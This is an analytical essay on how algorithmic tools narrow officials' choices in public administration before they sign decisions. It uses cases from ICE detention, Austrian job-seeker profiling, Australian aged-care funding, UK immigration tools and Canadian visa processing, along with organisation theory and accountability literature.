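# Delegated autonomy in public administration: officials keep formal authority while algorithms preselect the options

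## Formal authority, real authority and preselected options

Under delegated autonomy in public administration, an official keeps the legal power to decide a case while a computer system fixes or narrows the options beforehand. The system may sort the files, drop some possible outcomes or recommend one. Scholars disagree about who decides in such an arrangement and whether it is bad.

Suppose a benefits officer has forty new applications for a hardship payment on Monday morning. The statute gives her alone the power to decide them, and she may pay in full, pay in part, refuse, or hold the file until the applicant finds a missing document. Her screen shows ten of the forty, each with a three-line summary, a risk score and two buttons, "pay" and "refuse", one of them already highlighted. By lunchtime she has signed ten decisions. She still has all her legal power, but a formula she has never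 seen picked the ten files, and some months earlier a project team left out part payment because it was too complicated to program.

Formal authority is her legal right to make these decisions. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the legal right. Discretion is her freedom to choose between lawful outcomes, of which there are four here. Preselection covers anything the system does before her judgement begins: removing options, selecting and ranking files, setting a default, and summarising the evidence. Those who set the options are the managers, data scientists, vendors and ministers who design, configure, buy or order the system.

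Delegated autonomy can arise in decision support, where a system's output goes to an official who takes the final decision. This is probably the usual case, since according to *The Use of Algorithmic Systems by Public Administrations*, most of the applications that public bodies rely on in their decision-making still serve primarily to inform. Under full automation, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments, no official takes a final decision, so there is no official's choice to narrow. An officer who draws up the shortlist herself, say by filtering her queue for applicants with children, has not delegated anything either, because the software carries out a choice that she made and can undo. And where the statute allows only one outcome on given facts, a system that offers only that outcome removes no discretion.

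There is no agreed originator of the phrase "delegated autonomy" in the study of public administration, and engineers already use it for something else. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) uses it to mean that a human operator hands a task to a machine, such as a drone on a planned flight path, and keeps the power to step in. Unlike that operator, the benefits officer may not know what she has handed over.

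Several neighbouring labels cover part of the same ground:

- "Artificial discretion" comes from Young, Bullock and Lecy, in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, who compare AI with human officials at tasks that require nontrivial decisions, whether or not an official signs afterwards.
- "Quasi-automation" is the term of Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, for a process that would be completely automatic but for a human who rubber-stamps the result.
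- "Algorithmic administrative authority" is the legal scholar Anca-Monica Ardeleanu's name for a framework in which competence stays with officials while algorithms increasingly shape what they know and how they choose; Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026) carries the abstract.

*The autonomy paradox* (2026), written by a company executive and published by the World Economic Forum, describes the same pattern among recruiters and credit officers, who approve what a system has already ranked and filtered. The executive offers this as an illustration and gives no data on how often it happens.

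### Power over alternatives before AI

The idea that controlling the alternatives is a kind of control over the decision is much older than these systems. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that defining the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power, because it determines which conflicts people get to fight about. Two years later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used this idea in "Two Faces of Power" to criticize how their colleagues measured power. A researcher who counts who wins the open decisions will miss the people who keep awkward issues from coming up for decision. An auditor of the benefits office would have the same problem, because the log would show that the officer decided all ten cases but not that she was unable to select a part payment.

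In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), the organisation theorist Herbert Simon treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises, some about facts and some about values. An organisation can therefore steer its members without giving them orders, by supplying the premises. In *Organizations* (1958), he and James March described uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. The recipient has little means of checking the inference and must trust whoever drew it. A risk score fits this description closely. It reduces payslips, addresses and past claims to a number that doesn't show any of the doubt in the payslips.

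Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argues that public employees who deal with citizens face to face make real choices, with substantial discretion over benefits and sanctions. Preselection matters largely because it can narrow those choices. Lipsky writes that these employees' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, 2002, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*). In his account, much policy is made in crowded offices and never passes through a legislature.

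### How discretion moved to the designers

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis studied how computers had changed this kind of official. Their history of Dutch student grants follows one agency before, during and after delegated autonomy. In the early system, officials at the State Student Grants Department had enormous leeway to decide whether a student was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how large it should be. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and telephoned students to ask how they were doing. They also gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

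Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print officers' decisions. Printing required standard layouts, which required fixed categories, which in turn required officers to collect the same information about everyone. By the early 1980s, officers could only accept or reject what the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice, as Bovens and Zouridis describe it, they pressed a button. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 removed even this choice. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided and printed the letter, and a person looked at the application only if the student objected.

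The agency had delegated autonomy for some years before 1986 and full automation afterwards. Bovens and Zouridis instead distinguish three types of bureaucracy: street-level, where case managers decide; screen-level, where the computer has the leading role and officials work through it; and system-level, where no official handles an individual case unless a citizen complains. They class the 1986 agency as screen-level even though its form processors decided nothing, so working at a screen is a poor guide to whether an official makes decisions.

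Bovens and Zouridis's main claim is that the lost discretion moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, whom they regard as the equivalents of the old street-level bureaucrats. To turn the statute into decision trees, these people had to choose which definitions to use and decide what the vague terms meant. In one example, the administrative court rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses, which had been built into the system.

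The effect of software in these agencies is hard to isolate because legislators also removed some of the officials' options. The 1986 Act itself laid down the assessment in detail. In the other case, traffic fines, the Netherlands moved speeding from criminal to administrative law in 1990, the same year it introduced the information system that processed the fines. Before then, a driver who could show that a road sign was missing might get a lower fine from the prosecutor. Afterwards, the statute no longer allowed this, and the collection agency was not equipped to do it either.

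Bovens and Zouridis also limit the claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, ideally one with if/then rules. They leave open whether the same shift would occur in teaching, nursing or policing. Young and colleagues have since written that AI is accelerating the shift, which would extend the argument to tasks that nobody could have written as a decision tree in 1986.

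### Counting who has real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) popularized the terms "formal authority" and "real authority", and its model can be used to quantify the gap between them. In the model, a principal holds formal authority, and an agent searches among at least three possible projects and recommends one. At first, neither knows what any project would yield. The agent finds out with probability *e* and the principal with probability *E*. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort, though effort becomes more burdensome as it increases.

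An informed principal picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. An uninformed principal approves the agent's recommendation, because at least one of the projects would be very bad for her and she might pick it if she chose without information. Following an informed agent is better for her as long as their preferences are not too far apart.

The agent therefore has real authority when he is informed and the principal is not, which happens in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. For a system that produces a recommendation for every file, *e* is 1 and the share is 1 − *E*. If the benefits officer has time to investigate one file in ten, *E* is 0.1 and the system has real authority over the other nine, although she signs all ten.

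What this costs depends on how well the recommendations serve her purposes. Let *B* be the value of the best outcome from her point of view, and let α be the fraction of *B* that she gets on average when the agent's favourite goes through. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

If α is 0.8 and the system always makes a recommendation, investigating one file in ten yields 0.1*B* + 0.9 × 0.8*B*, or 0.82*B* per file, compared with 0.8*B* for never investigating. This gain is small and shrinks as α rises, because the return on extra investigation is (1 − α*e*)*B*. Good recommendations therefore make it sensible to check less, and real authority shifts to the system where following it does the least harm. A high value of 1 − *E* indicates who controls the outcome, but is not by itself evidence that the outcomes are bad.

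Overload and urgency also shift real authority to the agent. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal who supervises more agents has less attention for each, and that one who faces a short deadline makes only a cursory check, or none if the agent's interests are close enough to hers. Wagner, writing about border guards and police who receive risk scores computed from airline passenger records, cites a 2014 figure, attributed to the EU border agency Frontex, that a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Wagner reasonably infers that guards have no longer than this to weigh a computer's output.

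The model needs some adjustment to fit a government office. Aghion and Tirole's agent is a person with career interests who works harder at finding good projects when his boss overrules him less. The principal gives up some control in return for that extra initiative. A scoring system runs the same calculation however often officials override it, so an agency that gives up control gains no extra initiative, except perhaps from the vendor's staff. The system also has no preferences of its own, so when α is below 1, the cause is either errors or the objectives built in by those who set the options, such as cutting costs or clearing a backlog.

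Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that the principal approves blindly only as long as the recommendation cannot leave her worse off than doing nothing. Where it can, she may use her formal authority to withhold her signature until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful option. This qualification may matter more for hardship payments than for corporate projects. A wrongful refusal of a hardship payment is harm of this sort, so an officer who can demand the evidence behind a score keeps more control than 1 − *E* implies. But this works only if she can verify the evidence, and a bare score, with its uncertainty already absorbed, contains none that she could check.

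### The option that is not on the screen

Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out the most distinctive feature of preselection, which is that a system can make an option unavailable. In the model, an informed principal learns about every candidate project and can choose any of them. The agent can withhold what he knows, but he cannot remove a project. If the right outcome in a case is part payment and the system's screen has no button for it, an officer who investigates for a week and reaches the right answer still cannot enter it.

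As a rough model, let *r* be the share of files in which the system has removed the right outcome, and assume that these files are no more likely than others to attract her attention. She then controls the outcome in at most *E*(1 − *r*) of cases. If *r* is 0.05, an officer who investigated everything would still lack control over the outcome in one file in twenty. More time and better training raise *E* but do not change *r*. She also cannot investigate the thirty applications that never reached her screen on Monday, because she does not know they exist.

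Simon's 1951 definition of authority, which Aghion and Tirole quote, already limits what a boss can choose, because the worker obeys only within an "area of acceptance". A boss who gives an order outside that area learns where the limit is when the worker refuses. An officer whose software offers only two buttons gets no such refusal, and after years of using it can come to think that the law allows only two outcomes.

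*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support in organisations, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI. It argues that a system that proposes the menu and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers retain formal sign-off. The paper also finds that older theories of delegation assume the organisation ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them. This may well be true of a benefits agency as a whole, but not of the officer, who cannot add a button and, in many offices, cannot find out who could. Wagner and colleagues (2025) accordingly ask what options humans in such systems receive, as well as what data and time they have, but *E* includes only data and time.

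### Accountability

If someone other than the official who signs a decision can hold real authority over it, it matters who has to answer for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor has to explain and defend its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the word's frequent use as a loose term for good government, and one can test whether a case meets it.

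Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, is necessary. Some consider reporting, justification and debate sufficient. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of them, even if nobody ever imposes any, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He also counts informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation, and consequences that come from outside the forum. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still prompt a parliament to act.

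Under Bovens's definition, an agency that publishes its scoring formula is transparent, but it is accountable for choosing that formula only if a particular body can question the people who chose it and they may face consequences. Consultation before the launch does not count as accountability, because the definition concerns past conduct. The benefits officer meets the definition because a tribunal can ask her why she refused an application, and she can give reasons for choosing "refuse" over "pay". But the project team left out a third button, and she is in no position to justify its absence.

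## How a system narrows the choice before an official looks

Leaving a button off the benefits officer's screen is only one form of preselection. Officials can notice and resist some forms much more easily than others.

### Removing an outcome

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains some of the people it arrests and releases others while their cases proceed. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gave ICE officers a program for this decision, the Risk Classification Assessment. According to *Punishing with Impunity*, a law review article based on data released under the Freedom of Information Act, the department wanted to reduce detention by basing it on the risk that a person would flee or be dangerous. The program recommended detention, release or referral to a supervisor. Officers could override its recommendation, but supervisors could overrule them.

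ICE later reduced the outcomes the tool could recommend. The Intercept (2020) reported on records showing that bond (release against a deposit) disappeared as an option in 2015. On 5 June 2017 ICE also removed "release". ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the department's explanation that it wanted to align the process with an executive order against "catch and release". The officers' legal duties had not changed. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* points out that the statute and regulations on discretionary detention require ICE to decide each person's case individually.

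Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, estimated the effect of the 2017 software change by looking for a sudden jump in outcomes on the day ICE made it, a method called regression discontinuity in time. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Comparing 2016 with 2018 would have mixed the software's effect with the new administration's other changes to immigration enforcement. A jump on the day of the change is much harder to attribute to anything but the software, unless ICE also began arresting different people or changed some other rule that day.

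After June 2017, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers could still order a release, but they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. Hausman also found that supervisors had become more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. The change was less restrictive than removing the release option, but use of that option still fell by half.

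Several changes together caused the halving. On the same day, ICE cut the share of cases that the tool referred to supervisors by two-thirds, so many cases that would previously have had no recommendation now came with a recommendation to detain. ICE also changed the flight-risk scores, and Hausman could not separate their effect from that of the recommendations. He also could not compare nationalities or racial groups, because the data contained no demographic information.

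Before the change, officers rejected the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. A release recommendation may therefore have mattered mainly because it raised the possibility of release in cases where the officer would not have thought of it. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence might explain the difference in rejection rates, since, unlike judges who set bail, they answer to supervisors.

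These estimates describe 2017, and ICE can quietly change the settings again, as it did then. In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026), a data scientist and Army Reserve officer, argues that removing an option in software can bind officials across thousands of cases without the public notice that US law usually requires for a binding rule. He makes a related argument about eCAT, the program US disability examiners use to write up their decisions. He also reports that ICE was still expanding its use of algorithmic tools in May 2026.

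### Choosing which cases officials see

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 400 contain errors. Its system flags 500 claims for officials to review, and 200 of these contain errors. The officials judge these claims perfectly, so they confirm the 200 errors and reject the other 300 flags. Their 60% override rate looks like vigorous human control, even though they never see the other 9,500 claims, which contain the remaining 200 errors.

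The override rate would not reveal this problem at any setting. If a more precise system sent only 250 claims and still caught 200 errors, the override rate would drop to 20%, but officials would still miss 200 errors. If the agency lowered the threshold and sent 2,000 claims containing 350 errors, officials would reject 82.5% of the flags and miss only 50 errors. The rate measures only how often the system is wrong about the claims it sends. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, *E* seems to be 1 because these officials investigate every file they receive, but across all the claims it is 0.05.

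Selection like this can still make good use of officials' time. A random batch of 500 claims would contain about 20 errors, and the system finds ten times as many for the same work. An agency that can check only 500 claims has to leave the other 9,500 unchecked however the 500 are chosen. But if officials had picked the 500 themselves, they would know what they had decided to leave out.

The agency could find out what it is missing by having officials check a random sample of the unflagged claims. In this example, 500 extra checks would turn up 10 or 11 errors on average, and usually between 4 and 17. From that, the agency could estimate that about 200 errors remain, give or take 120. But the checks would double the officials' workload and correct only a handful of claims, so a busy agency might not do them.

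Someone must also define what counts as an error. If managers ask for a system that finds overpayments, officials will rarely see the cases of people who receive too little, however carefully they check the flagged files. Being selected is also a burden in itself, here for 300 people whose claims were correct. The Dutch model that selected childcare benefit applications for manual checks is of this type.

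Like the override rate, research on discretion can miss the effect of selection because it considers only the outputs that officials receive. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025. They mention that automated systems can reduce officials' workload by selecting cases, but they coded discretion as "curtailed" where officials had become less able to override the system's outputs. The officials in the example can override every output they receive, so their discretion would not count as curtailed.

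### Sorting people into tracks

The Austrian Public Employment Service (AMS) developed a system that used personal data to assess how likely job seekers were to find work. The Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), usually called the AMS algorithm, put each person into a group with high, medium or low prospects. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the group determined access to different support measures and funding pools. Poland's profiling of the unemployed also used three groups.

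An adviser without such a system can match a person directly to any measure on offer. When a system sorts people into three groups, the adviser first accepts or corrects the person's group, then chooses from the measures the service has attached to it. Correcting the group helps if the system has misjudged the person. If the group is right but the person needs a measure reserved for another group, the adviser can offer it only by entering a group she knows to be wrong.

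Deciding which group gets which measures is also a policy choice, and the service cannot make it from predictions of job prospects alone. A person with poor prospects might benefit from an expensive training course more than anyone else, or hardly at all, so the service would need to estimate how much the course changes that person's chances. A service that gives most of its training places to the middle group has judged that the money does the most good there, but the adviser sees only the group label on a person's file.

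In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited AMAS. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, and netzpolitik.org's *Schlagwort* page on automated decision-making reported that the system could go into use nationwide the following spring. The Administrative Court, a higher court, then overturned that judgment and called for a new review. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, according to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025).

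The central issue in the case was Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The court found that advisers always interviewed the job seeker first, were trained to assess prospects independently, and had explicit authority to correct the system's value. It concluded that the assessment was the advisers' responsibility. These findings establish the advisers' formal authority. Showing that they also had real authority would require knowing how often they changed a value and what happened when they did.

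Nobody is likely to find out now. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had already had to delete all the data and that the project is definitively over. The judgment remains, and in it the court treated the power to correct the group as enough.

### Fixing the amount

In Australia, an algorithm determines how much government-funded help an older person receives at home. A trained assessor visits or calls the person and records their health, abilities and circumstances in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The algorithm then converts the answers into one of eight funding levels (HelloCare, 2025), and a second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue. Another official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the classification decision under section 78 of the Aged Care Act.

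Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had to accept the home support level the program assigns, according to *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. The program still has an override function. Assessors may use it to recommend short-term programmes such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in residential care, but not to move someone from home support level 3 to level 4.

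The department argues that the law leaves no choice, because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribes the criteria for each level and doesn't allow an ongoing classification that differs from the tool's. If so, the tool itself removes no discretion. But the Rules do not contain the whole calculation. The algorithm considers what the person can do, how well existing help meets the person's needs, and "compounding factors" that make a case more complex. According to an internal email of October 2025, the Rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. A delegate therefore could not use the Rules alone to work out the classification that the law requires her to make.

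A year later, on 6 October 2026, the department published some of the missing detail about the classification algorithm, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. The Ombudsman also criticised the legal drafting. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his finding that the department had misunderstood important parts of the law it had drafted, and might still do so.

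Assessors can no longer adjust the level. A Senate inquiry heard that the government decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports. Yet guidance for assessors from May 2025, which HelloCare cites, still stated that they could accept or adjust the result.

The department also had some warning about relying on the trial data for this purpose. It had collected 22,002 assessments in a pilot that started in April 2023, and hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review them. Taylor Fry's report, which is among the released papers, treats it as important that a human might still make the final funding decision. The report excludes from its scope the question of whether the system would perform well enough to remove that human, and says it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without direct funding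 consequences. The department later defended the tool by citing the pilot and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, counts 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, which is 59% of the two groups combined. Most of the remaining requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. These results suggest that the people who complained often had a point, but the 59% can't be applied to all classifications, since people who are content with theirs don't ask for a review.

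The department has since given officials more control over the answers, though not over the result. From 29 June 2026, a delegate can return a finished assessment so that the assessor can correct or add information, and the algorithm then runs again. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* quotes Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, who calls this a workaround. The change will help when the first assessment contained a mistake. When the answers are accurate but the level still looks wrong, the assessor has no legitimate way to change it and may be tempted to adjust the answers until a better level comes out, which would leave a slightly inaccurate description of the person on file.

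The Senate passed a bill that would let qualified assessors overturn the tool's result where it has underestimated a person's needs or priority. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* names the Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock as the bill's sponsors. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the governing Labor party opposed the bill, although the minister promised a new oversight step of his own.

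On 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman reported that assessors still had no legal authority to replace the system's decisions. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and recommended letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and has ordered an independent review due in the first half of that year. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee has also called for an immediate change in the law to permit overrides.

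### Making one answer easier

A system can leave every option open but still discourage officials from choosing one by making it more work. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, or IPIC, recommends what immigration officials might do next. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that IPIC bases these recommendations on business rules that include or exclude certain conditions. The aim is to free staff for casework they would otherwise put off while "searching for the next suitable action or record to consider".

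IPIC therefore both selects files and proposes an action. An official who disagrees with the proposal has to do some of the searching and thinking the tool was meant to spare her, while agreeing takes no further effort. This would be true even if the screen handled both answers the same way.

Agencies can widen the difference between accepting and overriding a result by requiring an explanation only for overrides. The Australian tool prompts assessors for a reason when they override its result, and the department has said that it will monitor overrides when managing its contracts with the assessors' employers. An assessor who overrides a result, even for a permitted purpose, therefore creates a record that the department may ask her employer about.

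A small calculation shows how a minor chore can change decisions. Suppose a caseworker would give up 20 minutes of her time to avoid a wrong decision in either direction. If accepting and rejecting take equally long, she rejects a recommendation whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. Now suppose every rejection requires five minutes of typing. If *p* is the probability, in her view, that the recommendation is wrong, rejecting it is worthwhile only when

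20*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 5,

that is, when *p* is above 0.625. She will now sign a recommendation that she considers 60% likely to be wrong. The effect grows as she becomes busier, because five minutes then costs her more.

Asking officials to explain why they reject a system's recommendation discourages careless rejections and gives a manager or a court something to review. An agency that also asked for a short reason for acceptances would keep these benefits and remove the bias toward accepting, though it would lose some of the time the tool saves.

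Outsiders have struggled to establish how strongly IPIC influences its users' choices, because the Home Office has kept part of the tool's workings secret. In November 2024 the regulator upheld the Home Office's decision to withhold details of the rules under an exemption for the operation of immigration controls (ICO, 2024). Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) challenged the Home Office's algorithmic tools before the same regulator in August 2025. The complaint includes redacted manuals for managers and caseworkers, along with a training guide to the business rules.

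### Summarising the file

The transcript of a UK asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to condense the transcript into a short document for the official who decides the claim. The official can still open the transcript and grant or refuse asylum. The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026, according to a parliamentary answer by the minister Alex Norris (*Asylum*, 2026).

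The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024, which provide the main public evidence. The first had 60 decision-makers using the tool and 15 working without it, and the second had 45 and 15. Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool. These figures come from participants' own logs of 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

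Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Only 26 users answered a survey about the remaining summaries. Of these, 23% (about six officials) were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information.

March and Simon's concept of uncertainty absorption describes the danger well. An applicant might give one date for her arrest, hesitate, and correct it through the interpreter a few minutes later. A summary with a single date may well have the right one, but an official who relies on it won't know there was any doubt, and so can't consider whether the hesitation counts against her or is to be expected from someone describing an arrest through an interpreter. The same problem arises when a summary leaves out a threat that the applicant mentioned only once.

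Unlike the recipient in March and Simon's account, the official can go back to the evidence. How often she does so depends partly on how easy it is. The pilot summaries did not cite the transcript passages they were based on, because the designers wanted to limit technical complexity. Some officials said they saved little time as a result. A second tool in the evaluation searches country policy documents and provides references. Its designers require officials to open the full document before relying on it.

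The Home Office relies on a similar duty for the summaries. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, they miss no evidence by using the summary, and the 23 minutes saved must come from faster reading or from not having to reread a transcript after a gap. This is possible, since users described the summary as a refresher. If they save the time by skipping pages, however, the summary is replacing the evidence, which the duty is supposed to prevent. The evaluation did not establish how users saved the time, and self-reported times cannot show this.

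The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion passed its quality review with and without the tool. None of the officials interviewed thought the summary had influenced the decision. The quality review is mildly reassuring, although the pilots were small. The interviews count for less, because officials would not know if an omission from the summary had influenced them.

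Both results also come from a pilot in which specialists had already removed the flawed summaries. A week before the launch, Norris was still citing the pilot's 9% as the error rate. When an MP then asked how the department would keep inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris pointed to the duty to read everything, quality checks on interviews and decisions, and feedback arrangements the department was still setting out. He did not mention checking each summary before use. Without such a check, about 9% of the summaries reaching officials would be flawed if the error rate stayed the same.

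Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by a digital rights campaign group, adds that nobody outside knows how the errors are distributed by nationality, language or complexity of the case. An average of 9% could hide a much higher rate for applicants who speak through an interpreter, for example. Applicants have little chance to catch mistakes themselves. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports a legal opinion that they do not see the summary and, as the lawyers understand it, do not learn that officials will use AI.

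### Which kinds of narrowing an official can see

The table ranks the six mechanisms from easiest to hardest for an official to notice. The ranking is a judgement about the cases above, and a different design could change any mechanism's position.

| Rank | What the system does | What the official can notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixes the amount | She sees the result and has instructions not to change it. |
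| 2 | Makes one answer easier | She meets the extra work each time she disagrees, but may not realise that she has begun to disagree less. |
| 3 | Sorts people into tracks | She sees the group and may correct it, but the reasons for linking it to certain measures are out of view. |
| 4 | Removes an outcome | She sees an ordinary recommendation. Only someone who remembers the earlier version will miss the old one. |
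| 5 | Summarises the file | She sees a complete-looking document and has to read the original to discover an omission. |
| 6 | Selects the cases | She sees nothing of the files that stayed behind. |

Removing an outcome ranks above summarising because an official needs to discover it only once. After a colleague tells her that the tool never recommends release, she can allow for this in every later case. But knowing that summaries sometimes leave things out doesn't tell her what is missing from the one in front of her. Linking each sentence of a summary to the transcript would help with this, and a regular random sample of unflagged claims would give officials some view of what selection hides.

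The degree of automation does not determine whether officials can see that a system has narrowed their choice. Putri and Syahrina use a scale by Boos that runs from systems that prepare information, through those that suggest a decision and those that carry one out unless a human intervenes, to those that replace the human. An asylum summary is at the low end, where humans supposedly retain full control, while the Australian funding level is close to the other extreme. Yet the Australian assessors knew at once what they had lost, and within a year their complaint had reached the Ombudsman and the Senate. An asylum official whose summary leaves out a threat has no reason to complain, because as far as she knows the file is complete.

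## The view that the official who signs still decides

For people who think that the official who signs still decides, it is enough that an asylum official with a flawed summary on her screen can open the transcript and grant the claim whatever the summary leaves out. They regard sorting, summarising and recommending as preparation, which clerks and standard forms did long before computers. The decision comes afterwards, when someone with the legal power to do so commits the state to an outcome. On this view, an official who signs a bad recommendation without much thought has still made a decision, though a careless one.

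### Legal power and the duty to give reasons

The legal argument begins with statutes, which usually give power to a person. Canada's immigration regulations, for example, provide that "an officer shall issue a work permit" when an examination establishes that the applicant meets the conditions, one of which is that he will leave when the permit expires. The officer may reject any computer-generated suggestion about whether he will leave. She must also give reasons for her decision, and a court can set it aside if those reasons are incoherent or fail to address important evidence.

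Applicants have tested this argument in a series of Canadian cases about Chinook, a tool that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses for applications to visit, study or work. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that a group of immigration officers built it outside the official case-management system, at first without legal oversight. The department began using it in March 2018 without telling applicants. IRCC's *Processing aids* describes Chinook as an Excel-based tool without artificial intelligence that brings together information officers would otherwise load screen by screen. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a brief for a parliamentary committee, states that an officer always makes the final decision and still reviews what the applicant submitted.

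*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by the legal scholar Paul Daly in Administrative Law Matters, quotes a judge's description of what officers see in the Chinook software. One module puts details such as age and marital status into columns. Another supplies ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can tailor to the applicant. The officer can also look at the application itself while working. Chinook therefore preselects in two ways, by summarising the file and by making a refusal quicker to write.

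In *Majid Haghshenas v. The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), an Iranian who wanted to start an elevator business in Canada challenged an officer's refusal of his work permit in the Federal Court. He argued that Chinook had replaced human input and that nobody had explained how this affected outcomes. Justice Henry Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. He wrote that the court had to review the record and the decision, because any other approach would "elevate process over substance", and that it would set aside an unreasonable decision "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

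Brown was probably wrong about the artificial intelligence, given IRCC's description of the tool. The immigration lawyer Prehar notes in a survey, *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works. Any mistake made little difference, since Brown considered the use of such software irrelevant. The refusal also suggests that a person read the application. The officer noted that the plan offered an engineer less than the provincial average salary, projected more than $540,000 in first-year profits without evidence of any clients, and budgeted for an office but not for a warehouse.

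Treating the officer as the decision-maker can also help applicants. In two 2023 study permit cases that Prehar discusses, *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, Justice Sébastien Grammond criticised officers for using stock sentences that did not show they had considered the facts. In *Khosravi* he added that if a tool gives an officer "a truncated vision of the application", the decision may well be unreasonable. In *Mehrara* (2024), the case Daly discusses, the Federal Court found that refusing a mother and her son was unreasonable because the refusals conflicted with the detailed evidence the family had submitted.

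The applicants in *Safarian* and *Mehrara* won without proving anything about the software. The reasons given did not fit the file, and the department could not excuse them by saying that a spreadsheet had supplied the wording. Perhaps the best legal argument for the view is that if the officer answers for everything in the decision, a court can treat the tool's mistakes as hers and correct them without first finding out how the tool works.

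Applicants have done much worse when they argued that Chinook had taken over the decision. In *Mehrara*, the family also claimed that the officer had fettered her discretion, meaning that she had let something other than the law restrict it. The court called this speculative. In the Federal Court's *Farzad Farshid v. The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), the applicant claimed that Chinook had made the decision before the officer opened his file. The judge answered that this claim "invites speculation" and that it did not change the court's role.

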